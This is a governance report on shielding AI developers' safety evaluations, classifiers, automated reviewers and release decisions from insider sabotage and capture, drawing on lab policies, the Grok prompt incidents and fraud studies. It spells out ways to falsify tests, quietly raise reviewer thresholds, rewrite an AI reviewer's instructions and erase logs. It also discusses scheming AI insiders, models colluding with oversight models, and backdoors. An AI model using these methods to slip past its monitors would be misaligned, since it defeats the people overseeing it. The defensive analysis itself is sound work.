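# Protecting centralized AI safety functions against insider sabotage and capture

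## What a central safety function does and how insiders can turn it

A central safety function is the team, automated system or person at an AI developer that has authority over safety evaluations, safeguards or release decisions. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. Someone then has to interpret the results and decide what protections a model needs and whether the company may use or sell it. Developers often centralize these judgments, which makes it clear who is responsible for them. But anyone who subverts the central function can approve a dangerous model or hide a bad test result, and colleagues elsewhere in the company may be unable to tell.

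Protecting such a function is partly a security problem, because an employee may tamper with it in secret, and partly a corporate governance problem, because executives can often get the result they want by giving an order.

### What the function decides

The first decision is which models need testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a committee of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. The committee also approves the threat models, written accounts of how a model could contribute to severe harm, which shape the tests. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations. If the committee wants more evidence, it can ask for slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which specialists try to make the model behave harmfully.

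A test's result depends as much on how hard the testers try to draw out the model's abilities as on which test they choose. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will look harmless unless they use a variant that rarely refuses, and better tools and prompting can raise its score. Anthropic (2026) admits in the public change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Still, a saboteur who wants a low score could leave out the same techniques and call it an oversight.

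Then someone decides what counts as a pass. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability, but it makes the final finding by judging all the evidence. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of its threshold for automating AI research, it conceded that such findings were getting harder to make with confidence and more subjective than it would like. These findings can determine which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designated a model "Critical" in cybersecurity for the first time, which requires safeguards during development as well as at release. An insider who slightly skews such a judgment leaves little that anyone could later prove false.

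Someone also controls the settings of safeguards and monitors. For a classifier, a model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content, an engineer chooses the score at which it blocks and which customers are exempt. A monitor that watches AI agents may check everything they do or only a sample. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes controls ranging from isolated environments during research to monitoring after release, so there are many settings to adjust. There can also be honest reasons to loosen them, such as reducing computing overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20% for the company's new monitoring.

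The function may also control who hears when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes an incident plan under which staff decide whether an event is a safety incident, how severe it is, and which internal teams to notify. *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills 2026), found that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. No board can read that many reports, so whoever sorts them largely determines what the board knows.

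The last part of the function is deciding whether to release a model and whether to use it inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies run their newest models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Anthropic, for example, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally at least six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters. The researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed." A safety function with authority only over public launches would have no control over this internal use.

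Some of these functions only advise. OpenAI's committee makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide, whereas the 2024 policy quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* left the final determination to the chief executive and one designated officer. Developers also increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), and Delaney and colleagues want companies to report when they use AI in "deployment gating", or deciding whether to deploy a model. If one model grades all the tests, an insider who can edit its instructions can change every grade.

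### The case for and against centralizing

Centralizing safety work has practical advantages. Few people can judge a virology test or a novel cyberattack, and a single team can bring them together. It can also hold every product to the same standard. If each product group set its own pass mark, the group closest to launch would have the strongest reason to set it low. When a model approaches a dangerous threshold, a standing team can act without first negotiating who decides, and it can be asked afterwards to explain its decision.

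The drawbacks come from the same features. An attacker has only one team to target, and if that team's members misunderstand a risk, nobody else may be looking for it.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. At the end of the month, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), based on a Financial Times report, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team and gave the work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risk. OpenAI denies disbanding the team and says its research leaders for each subject all report to one head of safety.

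The Next Web argued that a named team could at least be held to account by regulators, reporters and its own staff, and that after the change no single team had the full picture. The article also gave the opposing view that warnings sent to a central team can be filed without action, because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models. It said many security organizations have moved their analysts in with the engineers for that reason.

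Neither arrangement is enough to prevent sabotage. Dividing the work by subject puts a different person in charge of each risk, but the biology lead does not check the cyber lead's results, so the company may now have two people with sole control where it had one. If both leads answer to the same manager, that manager can pressure both. The argument for a central team is mostly about accountability, and a company can keep one accountable owner while making sure that somebody else can see the raw results and repeat the test.

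### Insiders, sabotage and capture

An insider is anyone with authorized access, including employees, contractors and executives. A contractor who grades a model's answers in a bioweapons evaluation is an insider, even if they have never visited the office. AI agents with access to company systems raise similar problems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls a scheming AI "somewhat analogous" to a human insider. It also raises a mixed case, in which a person and an AI system work together, wittingly or not. AI agents still need a separate term, because background checks and the threat of prison don't work on them.

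Sabotage is a deliberate, usually hidden act that makes the safety function give wrong results or stop working. An engineer commits sabotage by editing a scoring script to drop the model's most dangerous answers. Capture is a state in which the function serves the interests of those it should check, with or without a hidden act. For example, a safety team whose budget depends on the head of product may stop asking for tests that delay launches.

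An override is the use of rank or special access to set a control aside, as when a chief technology officer orders a release while the safety committee is still waiting for results. Overrides can be legitimate. OpenAI's rules, for example, allow its leaders to reject their safety committee's recommendations. The board can review an override that is recorded with reasons, whereas a quiet change to somebody's permissions may escape its notice.

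Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can both carry it out and conceal it. For instance, one engineer runs an evaluation and another computes the score from raw outputs that the first cannot edit. Collusion is cooperation to defeat a control that would have stopped any of the participants alone. The two engineers would be colluding if they agreed to discard the same failures. The collusion threshold is the smallest number of people or systems that can defeat a control by acting together, which is two in this example. One of them could be an AI model. OpenAI lists "colluding with oversight models" among the ways a model might undermine its safeguards.

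### Four ways the function fails

A false clearance is a decision that a model or change is safe when an uncorrupted process would have found it unsafe. An insider can produce one by choosing weak tests, moving the pass mark or altering the score. An insider can also leave the tests alone and tamper with the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes backdoors, which are harmful behaviors that stay dormant until triggered. A model with a backdoor can pass an evaluation that everyone ran in good faith. Outsiders can try to plant a backdoor by putting text on the public internet, where developers collect data for the first stage of training. The later stages use mostly private data, so an attacker usually needs inside access to tamper with them.

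Even when a test works, someone can keep a bad result from the people making the decision, for example by reclassifying an incident as minor or leaving a paragraph out of a report. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to explain any category of evidence they omit from their risk reports, because otherwise a reader cannot tell an intentional omission from a gap in the assessment.

An insider can secretly change a model's safeguards after an honest approval. For example, a company might approve a model on the understanding that a classifier will block certain requests, and a month later someone raises the score needed to block a request or adds an account to the exemption list. The release documents were accurate when signed, but they no longer describe the model in use.

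Wrongful blocking is the opposite case, in which the function stops a model or a change that is safe. An insider might do this to help a competitor, to hold back a rival project, or because they believe the company should build nothing further. The harm can go beyond lost revenue, since the blocked item may be a safer replacement for a model already in use. Delaney and colleagues list sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of a model as their main categories of harm, with no separate entry for wrongful blocking. Wrongful blocking is probably the easiest of the four to notice, because a product team that loses its launch will complain, while few people inside a company have a comparable reason to complain about a false clearance.

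### Who the insiders are

The familiar insider threat is an employee who acts maliciously. Banerjee and Aarne mention ideology and personal grievance as motives. They rate insider attacks on the integrity of AI systems as moderately likely, because legal penalties deter people but employees already have access and know where monitoring is weak. Junior engineers deserve as much attention as senior ones, since they handle training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) directly and attract less notice.

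Other insiders act for someone else, such as a foreign intelligence service, which may recruit or threaten an employee. Coercion calls for different protections than malice does, and Delaney and colleagues recommend confidential channels for employees who believe someone is targeting them. Developers also admit that they are weakest against insiders who act for others. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude both sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state from the threats covered by its ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models.

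Careless insiders can do a good deal of harm without intending to. Many monitoring schemes rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and training that penalizes bad reasoning may teach a model to hide it. Delaney and colleagues note that Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought at least twice, affecting Mythos Preview and two other models. The company was uncertain how much this had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. A saboteur might have wanted much the same outcome, and an investigator could struggle to tell from the training records alone whether the insider responsible was careless or malicious.

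Executives who apply pressure openly don't fit the usual picture of an insider threat well, because they may break no rules. A chief executive can, for example, keep asking why an evaluation isn't finished. Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders often have authority to override security controls, and can pass off unusual access as a business need or influence the internal review. They could go further and give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group.

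It can be hard even to agree on who the wrongdoer is. *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 for a "breach of trust" after they had accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. In the company's view the researchers were the insiders who had betrayed it, but if they were right about its priorities, the people who needed checking were those with the power to fire them.

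### The comparison with financial fraud

Companies have dealt with employees who steal for much longer than with employees who falsify AI evaluations, but the two problems are similar. An embezzler has legitimate access to the money, hides the theft behind ordinary-looking records, and gets around checks that assume good faith. Banerjee and Aarne cite Enron, Volkswagen and Theranos as evidence of what concentrated power without accountability can lead to. Enron, an energy company that hid its debts, is the classic accounting case. Volkswagen and Theranos are closer to the problem at an AI developer because they falsified tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected an emissions test and ran cleaner during it, and Theranos misrepresented what its blood-testing machines could do.

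The comparison is limited mainly because fraud seeks money and leaves accounts to reconcile, while sabotage of safety work may do neither. Banerjee and Aarne do not count financially motivated criminals among the leading threats to AI integrity, since ransomware or model theft pays better for less effort. They accept that someone might bias a model that investors rely on and trade ahead of the effect, but think this is too difficult to be attractive. An investigator who looks for unexplained wealth could therefore miss an ideological saboteur.

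Missing records are the harder problem. When a cashier steals, the cash in the till doesn't match the sales record. If an insider never runs a test, there may be no second record to compare, and poisoned training data can shape a model's behavior while "leaving no obvious fingerprints in the final system", as Banerjee and Aarne put it. Crude changes to a model's weights can be detected because they cause a sudden drop in performance, but the drop stands out only because developers routinely save copies of the model during training and can compare against them.

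Money is sometimes a motive too. Employees and executives who own shares stand to gain when a profitable model is released on time, and The Next Web noted that OpenAI's reorganization came ahead of an expected stock market listing. The comparison to fraud probably fits best when commercial pressure produces a false clearance, and it fits worst when a foreign intelligence service or a true believer wants the safety function to fail and isn't seeking money.

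## Finding where one person, team or system can act alone

Whether a company centralizes or divides its safety work, the danger is greatest where one person, team or system can do something harmful and also hide it. Protecting the safety function therefore starts with identifying those parties. An organization chart is a poor guide, because an engineer who can edit the test scores may sit several levels below anyone with a say in the release, or in another department.

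### Building an authority table

The usual tool is a table with one row for each safety-critical act. The first rows are the decisions that a safety function makes: which models to test, what counts as a pass, when to loosen a safeguard, which incidents to pursue, and whether to release. The table also needs rows for technical privileges, the permissions on computer systems that let someone bring about the same result as a decision without making it. For example, a company's conclusion that a model has passed a bioweapons test depends on a number in a results database. Anyone with write access to the database can change the number, and anyone who can edit the scoring script can change how it is calculated. An engineer who chooses which copy of the model goes to the test can send a weaker one.

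Each row of the table lists who can propose the act, carry it out, approve it, alter the record of it and investigate it afterwards. The entries should be job titles or named systems. "The safety team" is too vague because it could mean that five people must agree or that any one of them can act alone.

A row gets a mark if one party can bring about the act without anyone else's agreement and can also hide it, either by altering every record that would reveal it or by controlling whether anyone investigates. An engineer who can switch off a classifier at night but can't alter the log that the security team reads in the morning could do a lot of damage, but doesn't meet the second condition because they would probably be caught.

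Written policy will supply some of the entries, but the permissions set in the systems often differ from it. People keep old permissions when they change jobs. Emergency accounts skip the normal approvals, and automated programs run under accounts whose passwords several engineers may be able to read. Anyone who can grant a permission should count as already having it, because they could grant it to themselves, use it and then remove it. A good check is to reconstruct from the logs who did what the last time the act happened. If nobody can do this, the company has no record for an investigator to use.

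Blocking a model and clearing one need separate rows, because the people who can do each, and the people who would notice, may differ.

The finished table is sensitive. Delaney and colleagues warn that details of a company's protections against insiders could give malicious insiders a roadmap, and recommend sharing those details with regulators in a confidential annex. The company should also be careful about who sees the table internally. Whoever maintains it needs oversight too, because they could leave out their own row.

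### A worked example

Larkfield is an invented AI developer with 3,000 staff. Its safety team has 40 people, including five evaluation engineers who run the tests and a safeguards lead who looks after the classifiers. The head of safety signs every release. Larkfield also has an automated reviewer, a language model that reads every proposed code change and every incident report. It accepts the changes it rates as routine and closes the incidents it scores as minor. An engineer in the infrastructure department, outside the safety team, administers the reviewer.

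| Act | Propose | Carry out | Approve | Alter the record | Investigate | Who can act and hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score a dangerous-capability test | Head of safety | Any evaluation engineer | Head of safety, who sees only the reported score | Any evaluation engineer | Head of safety | Each evaluation engineer |
| Declare a model safe to release | Product manager | Head of safety | Head of safety | Head of safety | Head of safety | Head of safety |
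| Loosen a classifier's blocking threshold | Any safeguards engineer | Any safeguards engineer | Automated reviewer | Logging team | Security team | No one |
| Exempt a customer from a classifier | Sales manager | Safeguards lead | Safeguards lead | Safeguards lead | Security team | Safeguards lead |
| Close an incident report | Automated reviewer | Automated reviewer | No one, if the score is low | Reviewer's administrator | Head of safety, for open incidents only | Automated reviewer; its administrator |
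| Accept a change to the evaluation code | Any engineer | Automated reviewer | Automated reviewer | Reviewer's administrator | Security team, if the reviewer raises a warning | Automated reviewer; its administrator |
| Change the reviewer's instructions | Reviewer's administrator | Reviewer's administrator | Automated reviewer | Reviewer's administrator | Head of infrastructure, if the log shows a change | Reviewer's administrator |
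| Copy a model's weights | Any researcher | Any researcher | Two security officers | Logging team | Security team | No one |

Six of the eight rows are marked. The reviewer's administrator appears in the last column three times, but is not among the 40 people whose jobs the company considers safety work. The head of safety, whom most people would name as Larkfield's weak point, appears there once.

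The testing row contains five separate points of sole control, because any one of the five engineers can run a test, change the raw outputs and report the score. Hiring a sixth engineer with the same access would add another. The head of safety approves the result, but she sees only the score the engineer reported, so her approval does nothing to stop a false score.

Loosening a classifier and exempting a customer from it can both let somebody obtain dangerous answers, but only the row for exemptions is marked. The engineer who loosens the classifier leaves an entry in a log that another team keeps, whereas the safeguards lead keeps the exemptions in a list with no change history. Adding a history that the lead cannot edit would remove the mark.

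A mark doesn't show that the person it names has done anything wrong or measure how likely abuse is. An unmarked row may still be vulnerable to two people working together. The table can help readers see how someone could combine powers listed in different rows. For example, Larkfield's administrator could change the reviewer's instructions, get an altered scoring script accepted, and then restore the old instructions. Someone reading only the row for evaluation code might conclude that the reviewer had made an innocent mistake.

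### Who decides at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

An outsider can fill in part of such a table for real companies, since many publish how they make release decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include some provision for accountability, but they differ in who makes the final decision.

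Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, relies on Risk Reports that assess the company's models every three to six months. Some significantly more capable models get extra analyses between reports. Internal experts draft each report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. Afterwards, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, receive the report, the decision and the internal criticism.

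The board and the trust have to approve a report in advance only when the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The policy doesn't say who judges whether the case depends heavily enough on that argument to require their approval. That judgment should have its own row, because whoever makes it can decide whether the board gets a vote.

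Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, approves releases, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives complaints that someone has broken it. Anthropic has put limits on this role. Staff can complain instead to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and at least one board member receives any complaint about the officer's own conduct. The board also gets a quarterly update on all complaints, including those the company found baseless. At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, so anyone who falsified it would have to deceive people who may know the underlying work. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log, the trust has also been able to request an outside review and must approve the reviewer.

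At OpenAI, one person makes the final decision, either the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, though the board can reverse it. The Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, and members serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports.

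By the test used for Larkfield, OpenAI's chief executive can formally act alone but would have some trouble hiding it. The company commits to documenting the group's recommendations and its reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results, with limits for very sensitive information. What the board committee sees without asking is less clear. In the framework, the company promises the committee "visibility into processes", which could mean a copy of every report or an occasional briefing.

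Those rules date from April 2025. OpenAI was rewriting them by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), although it still used them to designate its Astra model on September 1. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, dated May 2026 and written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, refers to the 2025 rules for details of who decides on deployment. It lists the head of Preparedness among the officials who may propose changes to the new framework. By August, The Next Web reported, OpenAI was denying that it had disbanded the Preparedness team, so a table made in May would have needed checking again after three months.

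Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is organized around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under version 3.0, which dates from September 2025 and which Delaney and colleagues were still citing in April 2026, a corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. A safety case is a written argument that the risks are acceptable. The February 2025 edition gave three internal councils as examples of suitable bodies, including the AGI Safety Council. It is harder for one person to control a council's decision than one that needs only a single signature, at least if the council's members can vote freely. But the examples don't establish which council decides a given case, or whether an executive can overrule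 it.

These documents mostly cover formal authority and contain much less about technical privileges, with the main exception being access to model weights. OpenAI lists approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights, and in 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan to require the same and to end permanent high-level access to weights. These measures mainly protect against theft. Anthropic's plan also included mandatory review of production code, which might cover some safeguards, but neither company discloses how many people it takes to change a test score or a classifier's threshold.

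Anthropic's current policy has a more demanding standard for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers restrict the ability of all employees and contractors, "up to and including the company's CEO", to bypass the rules on using such models internally. This is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally.

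### How employees changed Grok's instructions

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show that people's technical access can differ widely from their formal authority. Both involved the system prompt of xAI's chatbot, Grok. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Anyone who can edit it can change the chatbot's behavior for every user within minutes, without retraining the model.

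In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help (covered by The Verge and TechCrunch, among others). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that the company reversed the change after users pointed it out. Whatever the motive, one employee was able to propose, approve and deploy the change.

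Three months later, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into its answers to unrelated questions on X, as CNBC and other outlets reported. On May 15, xAI said that someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time the day before, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. This time xAI had a code review process for prompt changes, but it admitted that the process had been "circumvented". It didn't publicly identify the person or explain how they had done it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a junior engineer had found a loophole or someone senior had used access they were supposed to have.

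xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, where people could comment on each change. It also promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. Publishing the prompts is useful if the published version matches the one in use. Somebody with direct access to the running system might change one and leave the other alone, so a person or program without that access has to compare them.

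xAI could give the time of the May change to Grok's prompt, so some record of it must have survived. But users noticed the changes first in both incidents, because Grok's answers were public and the effects were obvious. An altered scoring script has no similar group of users to notice it. METR found that xAI's safety policy relied more heavily than most on quantitative benchmarks, and a benchmark score from before a prompt change does little to help detect it.

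### Who controls the automated reviewer

Grok's prompt was part of a consumer product, but developers also write prompts for models that check other people's work. Delaney and colleagues describe internal models becoming part of code review, security monitoring and research, and warn that a rogue person or model could corrupt the AI evaluators used in training. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has sections on automated monitoring and reviews of code changes. It also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of one of the report's risk assessments.

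An automated reviewer belongs in the table as a holder of authority, even if it doesn't appear on the organization chart. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for RUSI, a British defense think tank, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by using legitimate access for unauthorized purposes. It adds that the definition still works if "entity" replaces "person". Larkfield's reviewer can close an incident that it ought to pass on, and the head of safety will never see it. The reviewer might do this because of a mistake, something in its training, or tampering.

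OpenAI's example for the middle of its three risk levels for loss of control is a model that can insert hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review and can exploit gaps in monitoring. If one AI agent writes the code and another approves it, the table needs to include both. It should also record whether they run on the same underlying model, since they may then share blind spots.

The reviewer has at least four parts that people can alter, and a different person may control each one.

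Access to an AI reviewer's weights matters even if nobody wants to steal them, because the weights determine how it judges code. Someone who can retrain the reviewer could teach it to ignore code containing a particular phrase. Someone who can choose which version runs could go back to an older, weaker one and describe the change as routine maintenance.

An automated reviewer's instructions are usually plain text, and adding one sentence may be enough to weaken its review. An administrator could tell Larkfield's reviewer to treat changes to the evaluation code as routine, perhaps giving the reason that the reviewer had raised too many false alarms. The reviewer also screens changes to its own instructions, but it does this by following the existing instructions, which the administrator wrote.

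Its thresholds determine how much reaches a human. Suppose Larkfield's staff file 200 incident reports a week, and the reviewer scores each from 0 to 100 and closes those below 30. In a typical week it closes 120 and leaves 80 for the safety team. If the administrator raises the threshold to 45, the reviewer might close 160 and leave 40. This would halve the safety team's queue without anyone deleting a report or falsifying a score. The closed reports could include one with a score of 38 from an engineer who noticed that some test results were missing. The head of safety may take the shorter queue to mean that there were fewer problems that week.

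An investigator would find any of this out from its logs. If the administrator can edit those logs, they can return the threshold to 30 the following Monday and delete both changes from the history. The investigator could still rerun the old reports through the reviewer and look for closed incidents that should have stayed open, but only if Larkfield had kept the reports and knew which version of the reviewer to use.

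An engineer who controls the software that passes code to the reviewer can also put some changes into use without sending them for review. The reviewer's weights, instructions and thresholds would be intact, and its logs would be accurate for everything it received. To detect the unreviewed changes, someone would have to compare the reviewer's log with a separate list of all the code that went into use.

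Automated review may also cover insiders. Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI analyze them for, among other things, concerning behavior by employees and AI systems. This could expose many of the acts in Larkfield's table. It would also give considerable power to anyone who can exempt an account from the analysis or change what the AI treats as concerning, so the table would need rows for those people too.

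At Larkfield, one engineer controls the weights, instructions, thresholds and logs, and the head of infrastructure can grant the same permissions to anyone, so the company has two people to worry about. At a larger developer, a machine-learning team might control the weights, a safety engineer the instructions and a logging team the records. This arrangement is safer if none of them can both change a result and erase the evidence. To check, the developer has to compare the permission lists for the model store, the configuration files, the log archive and the software that feeds the reviewer, because the same name may appear on several lists.

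## What fraud and insider-threat studies show about the risk

An authority table shows who could sabotage a safety function and hide it, but not how likely anyone is to try. There is no public collection of sabotage cases from AI developers, so the closest evidence comes from cases of employees who stole money or wrecked their employers' computer systems, and from security failures at places such as nuclear facilities.

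### The 2026 fraud study

The largest set of cases comes from *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the fourteenth edition of a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). Occupational fraud means enriching oneself by deliberately misusing an employer's resources or assets. Between July and September 2025, the ACFE asked fraud examiners to describe the largest such case each had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories.

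The table below groups the cases by the number of people involved and then by the rank of the main perpetrator. The last column is the median loss divided by the median duration.

| Who committed the fraud | Share of cases | Median loss | Median duration | Loss per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 51% | $55,000 | 12 months | $4,600 |
| Two people | 18% | $125,000 | 12 months | $10,400 |
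| Three or more people | 31% | $324,000 | 12 months | $27,000 |
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months | $6,300 |
| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months | $8,900 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months | $20,700 |

The median loss from frauds by three or more people was almost six times the median for people acting alone. ACFE suggests that this is partly because people working together can get around controls more easily. But if accomplices mainly helped to hide the fraud, one would expect group frauds to last longer, and they didn't. Perhaps each extra person helped with the concealment but could also make a mistake or talk. Groups may also aim for larger sums because they have to share them. The losses overlapped a lot, though. A quarter of the frauds by one person cost $250,000 or more, while a quarter of those by three or more people cost $65,000 or less.

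Collusion occurred in 49% of cases, but that figure does not measure how often two employees defeat a rule that requires both of them. Only 48% of the accomplices were other employees, and most of the rest were vendors or customers. Corruption, which includes bribery, featured in 45% of all the cases, and every bribe involves both a payer and a recipient.

Executives can approve larger payments than clerks, so it isn't surprising that they steal more. Their frauds also went on for almost two years before anyone stopped them, compared with eight months for ordinary employees. Employers were more lenient with owners and executives too, firing 52% of them compared with 75% of employees, and giving no internal punishment to 12% compared with 2%. Some of them owned the business, which probably explains part of the gap.

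ACFE also asked the examiners which control weakness had contributed most to the fraud. In 33% of cases it was a lack of controls, in 19% someone had overridden an existing control, and in 18% managers had failed to review the work. Overrides were about as common in frauds by junior staff as in frauds by executives, so a company can't prevent them just by watching its leaders. In executives' frauds, examiners blamed a poor "tone at the top" as often as overrides. At Larkfield, the safeguards lead's exemption list would be an example of a missing control, and the head of safety's approval of test scores would be an example of weak review.

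Most of the perpetrators tried to hide what they had done. Examiners found no attempt at concealment in 11% of cases, and in 28% the perpetrator had altered electronic documents or files. This supports marking the rows of an authority table where the same person can both take an action and change the record of it.

### What the fraud figures leave out

The study includes only frauds that someone discovered and traced to a culprit, so its durations leave out schemes that never came to light. If executives are better than junior staff at hiding fraud, the true gap in duration between the two groups could be wider than 15 months.

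Each examiner could submit only their largest case, which skews the sample further. Of the examiners who took part, 29% had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years. Frauds by groups and by executives tend to cost more, so both are probably more common in the study than among all the frauds that examiners investigate.

The ACFE study has no matching sample of organizations without a fraud, so it cannot show how likely an employee is to commit fraud or whether a particular rule prevents it. Suppose 1,000 companies let one clerk send payments, and 1,000 otherwise similar companies require two. In a year, clerks steal 50 times at the first group and five times at the second, where they have to collude. The two-person rule has cut thefts by 90%. But someone who studied only the 55 thefts would see that five involved collusion and, if those five were unusually large, might conclude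 that involving two people makes fraud worse.

The study's comparisons of anti-fraud controls have a similar problem. For each of the 18 controls it looked at, ACFE found a lower median loss at organizations that had the control. The median loss was $84,000 with management review and $186,000 without it. It was $100,000 with a code of conduct and $200,000 without one, but a written code is unlikely to halve losses by itself. Organizations that have one probably also have auditors and other controls, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this.

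The 18 controls include hotlines, surprise audits and job rotation, but not separation of duties. The examiners named a lack of independent checks as the main weakness in 4% of cases, but they could just as easily have put a company that let one person both make and approve payments under "lack of internal controls". The study therefore doesn't directly estimate how much an AI developer would gain by dividing its safety duties.

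Its cases also differ greatly from those likely to arise in AI evaluation. Only 15 of the perpetrators worked in research and development, and all the perpetrators were, by definition, enriching themselves.

### Employees who sabotaged computer systems

The closest systematic research on deliberate damage is two decades old. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents at American organizations between 1996 and 2002. Researchers from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University, found the incidents in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files. They then read the investigative records and interviewed people who had worked on the cases. They left out cases in which the insider mainly wanted money or information.

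One of the saboteurs was a system administrator at a defense manufacturer who resented his diminished role. He moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. This gave him sole control of both the software and the means of restoring it. After the company fired him for mistreating his colleagues, a logic bomb, a hidden program he had set to go off later, deleted the last copy of the software. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

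Most of the others had technical jobs too, and employers had given 90% of them administrator or other privileged access when hiring them. But only 43% still had authorized access at the time of the attack, and 59% no longer worked for the organization. Some used a colleague's password or an account they had secretly created. In about a quarter of the cases, the employer had failed to disable a departing worker's access. In their attacks, 61% of the insiders used nothing more sophisticated than ordinary commands, information from other people or weak physical security.

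Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases. Specific events set off 92% of them, most often a firing, a dispute with the employer or a demotion. In *Insider Threats*, the security writer Schneier objected that the choice of cases largely explains this result. A study of attacks on computer systems, rather than crimes that use them to make money, will mostly find people who wanted to destroy something, and they are likely to be angry with their employer. Schneier also noted that the study did not show how common such attacks are.

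In *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, three of the CERT researchers (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) later examined the 30 cases with the most complete files. They found that 97% of these insiders had worried a supervisor or coworker before the attack, and 93% had exploited weak access controls. In 87% of the cases, the insider had also made technical preparations that the organization missed, such as setting up a secret account or neglecting to make backups. One weakness the researchers listed was the ability to deploy code without anyone checking it or knowing about it, which would also let an engineer slip an altered scoring script into a safety evaluation.

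Moore and colleagues warn that their percentages can't be confidently generalized to other cases. The figure for worrying behavior is especially easy to misuse, because nobody counted how many honest employees behave the same way. Suppose one of Larkfield's 3,000 employees is a saboteur, and that a tenth of the honest staff argue with colleagues, turn up late or perform badly in a given year. A manager who investigated everyone with these signs would probably investigate the saboteur, but also about 300 innocent people. Some of the signs are also unfair, since the researchers' examples of personal predispositions include seizure disorders and poor hygiene. *Ongoing Personnel Security*, guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), is more cautious. It advises that a single sign will almost never identify an insider reliably, and that even a cluster may well have an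 innocent explanation.

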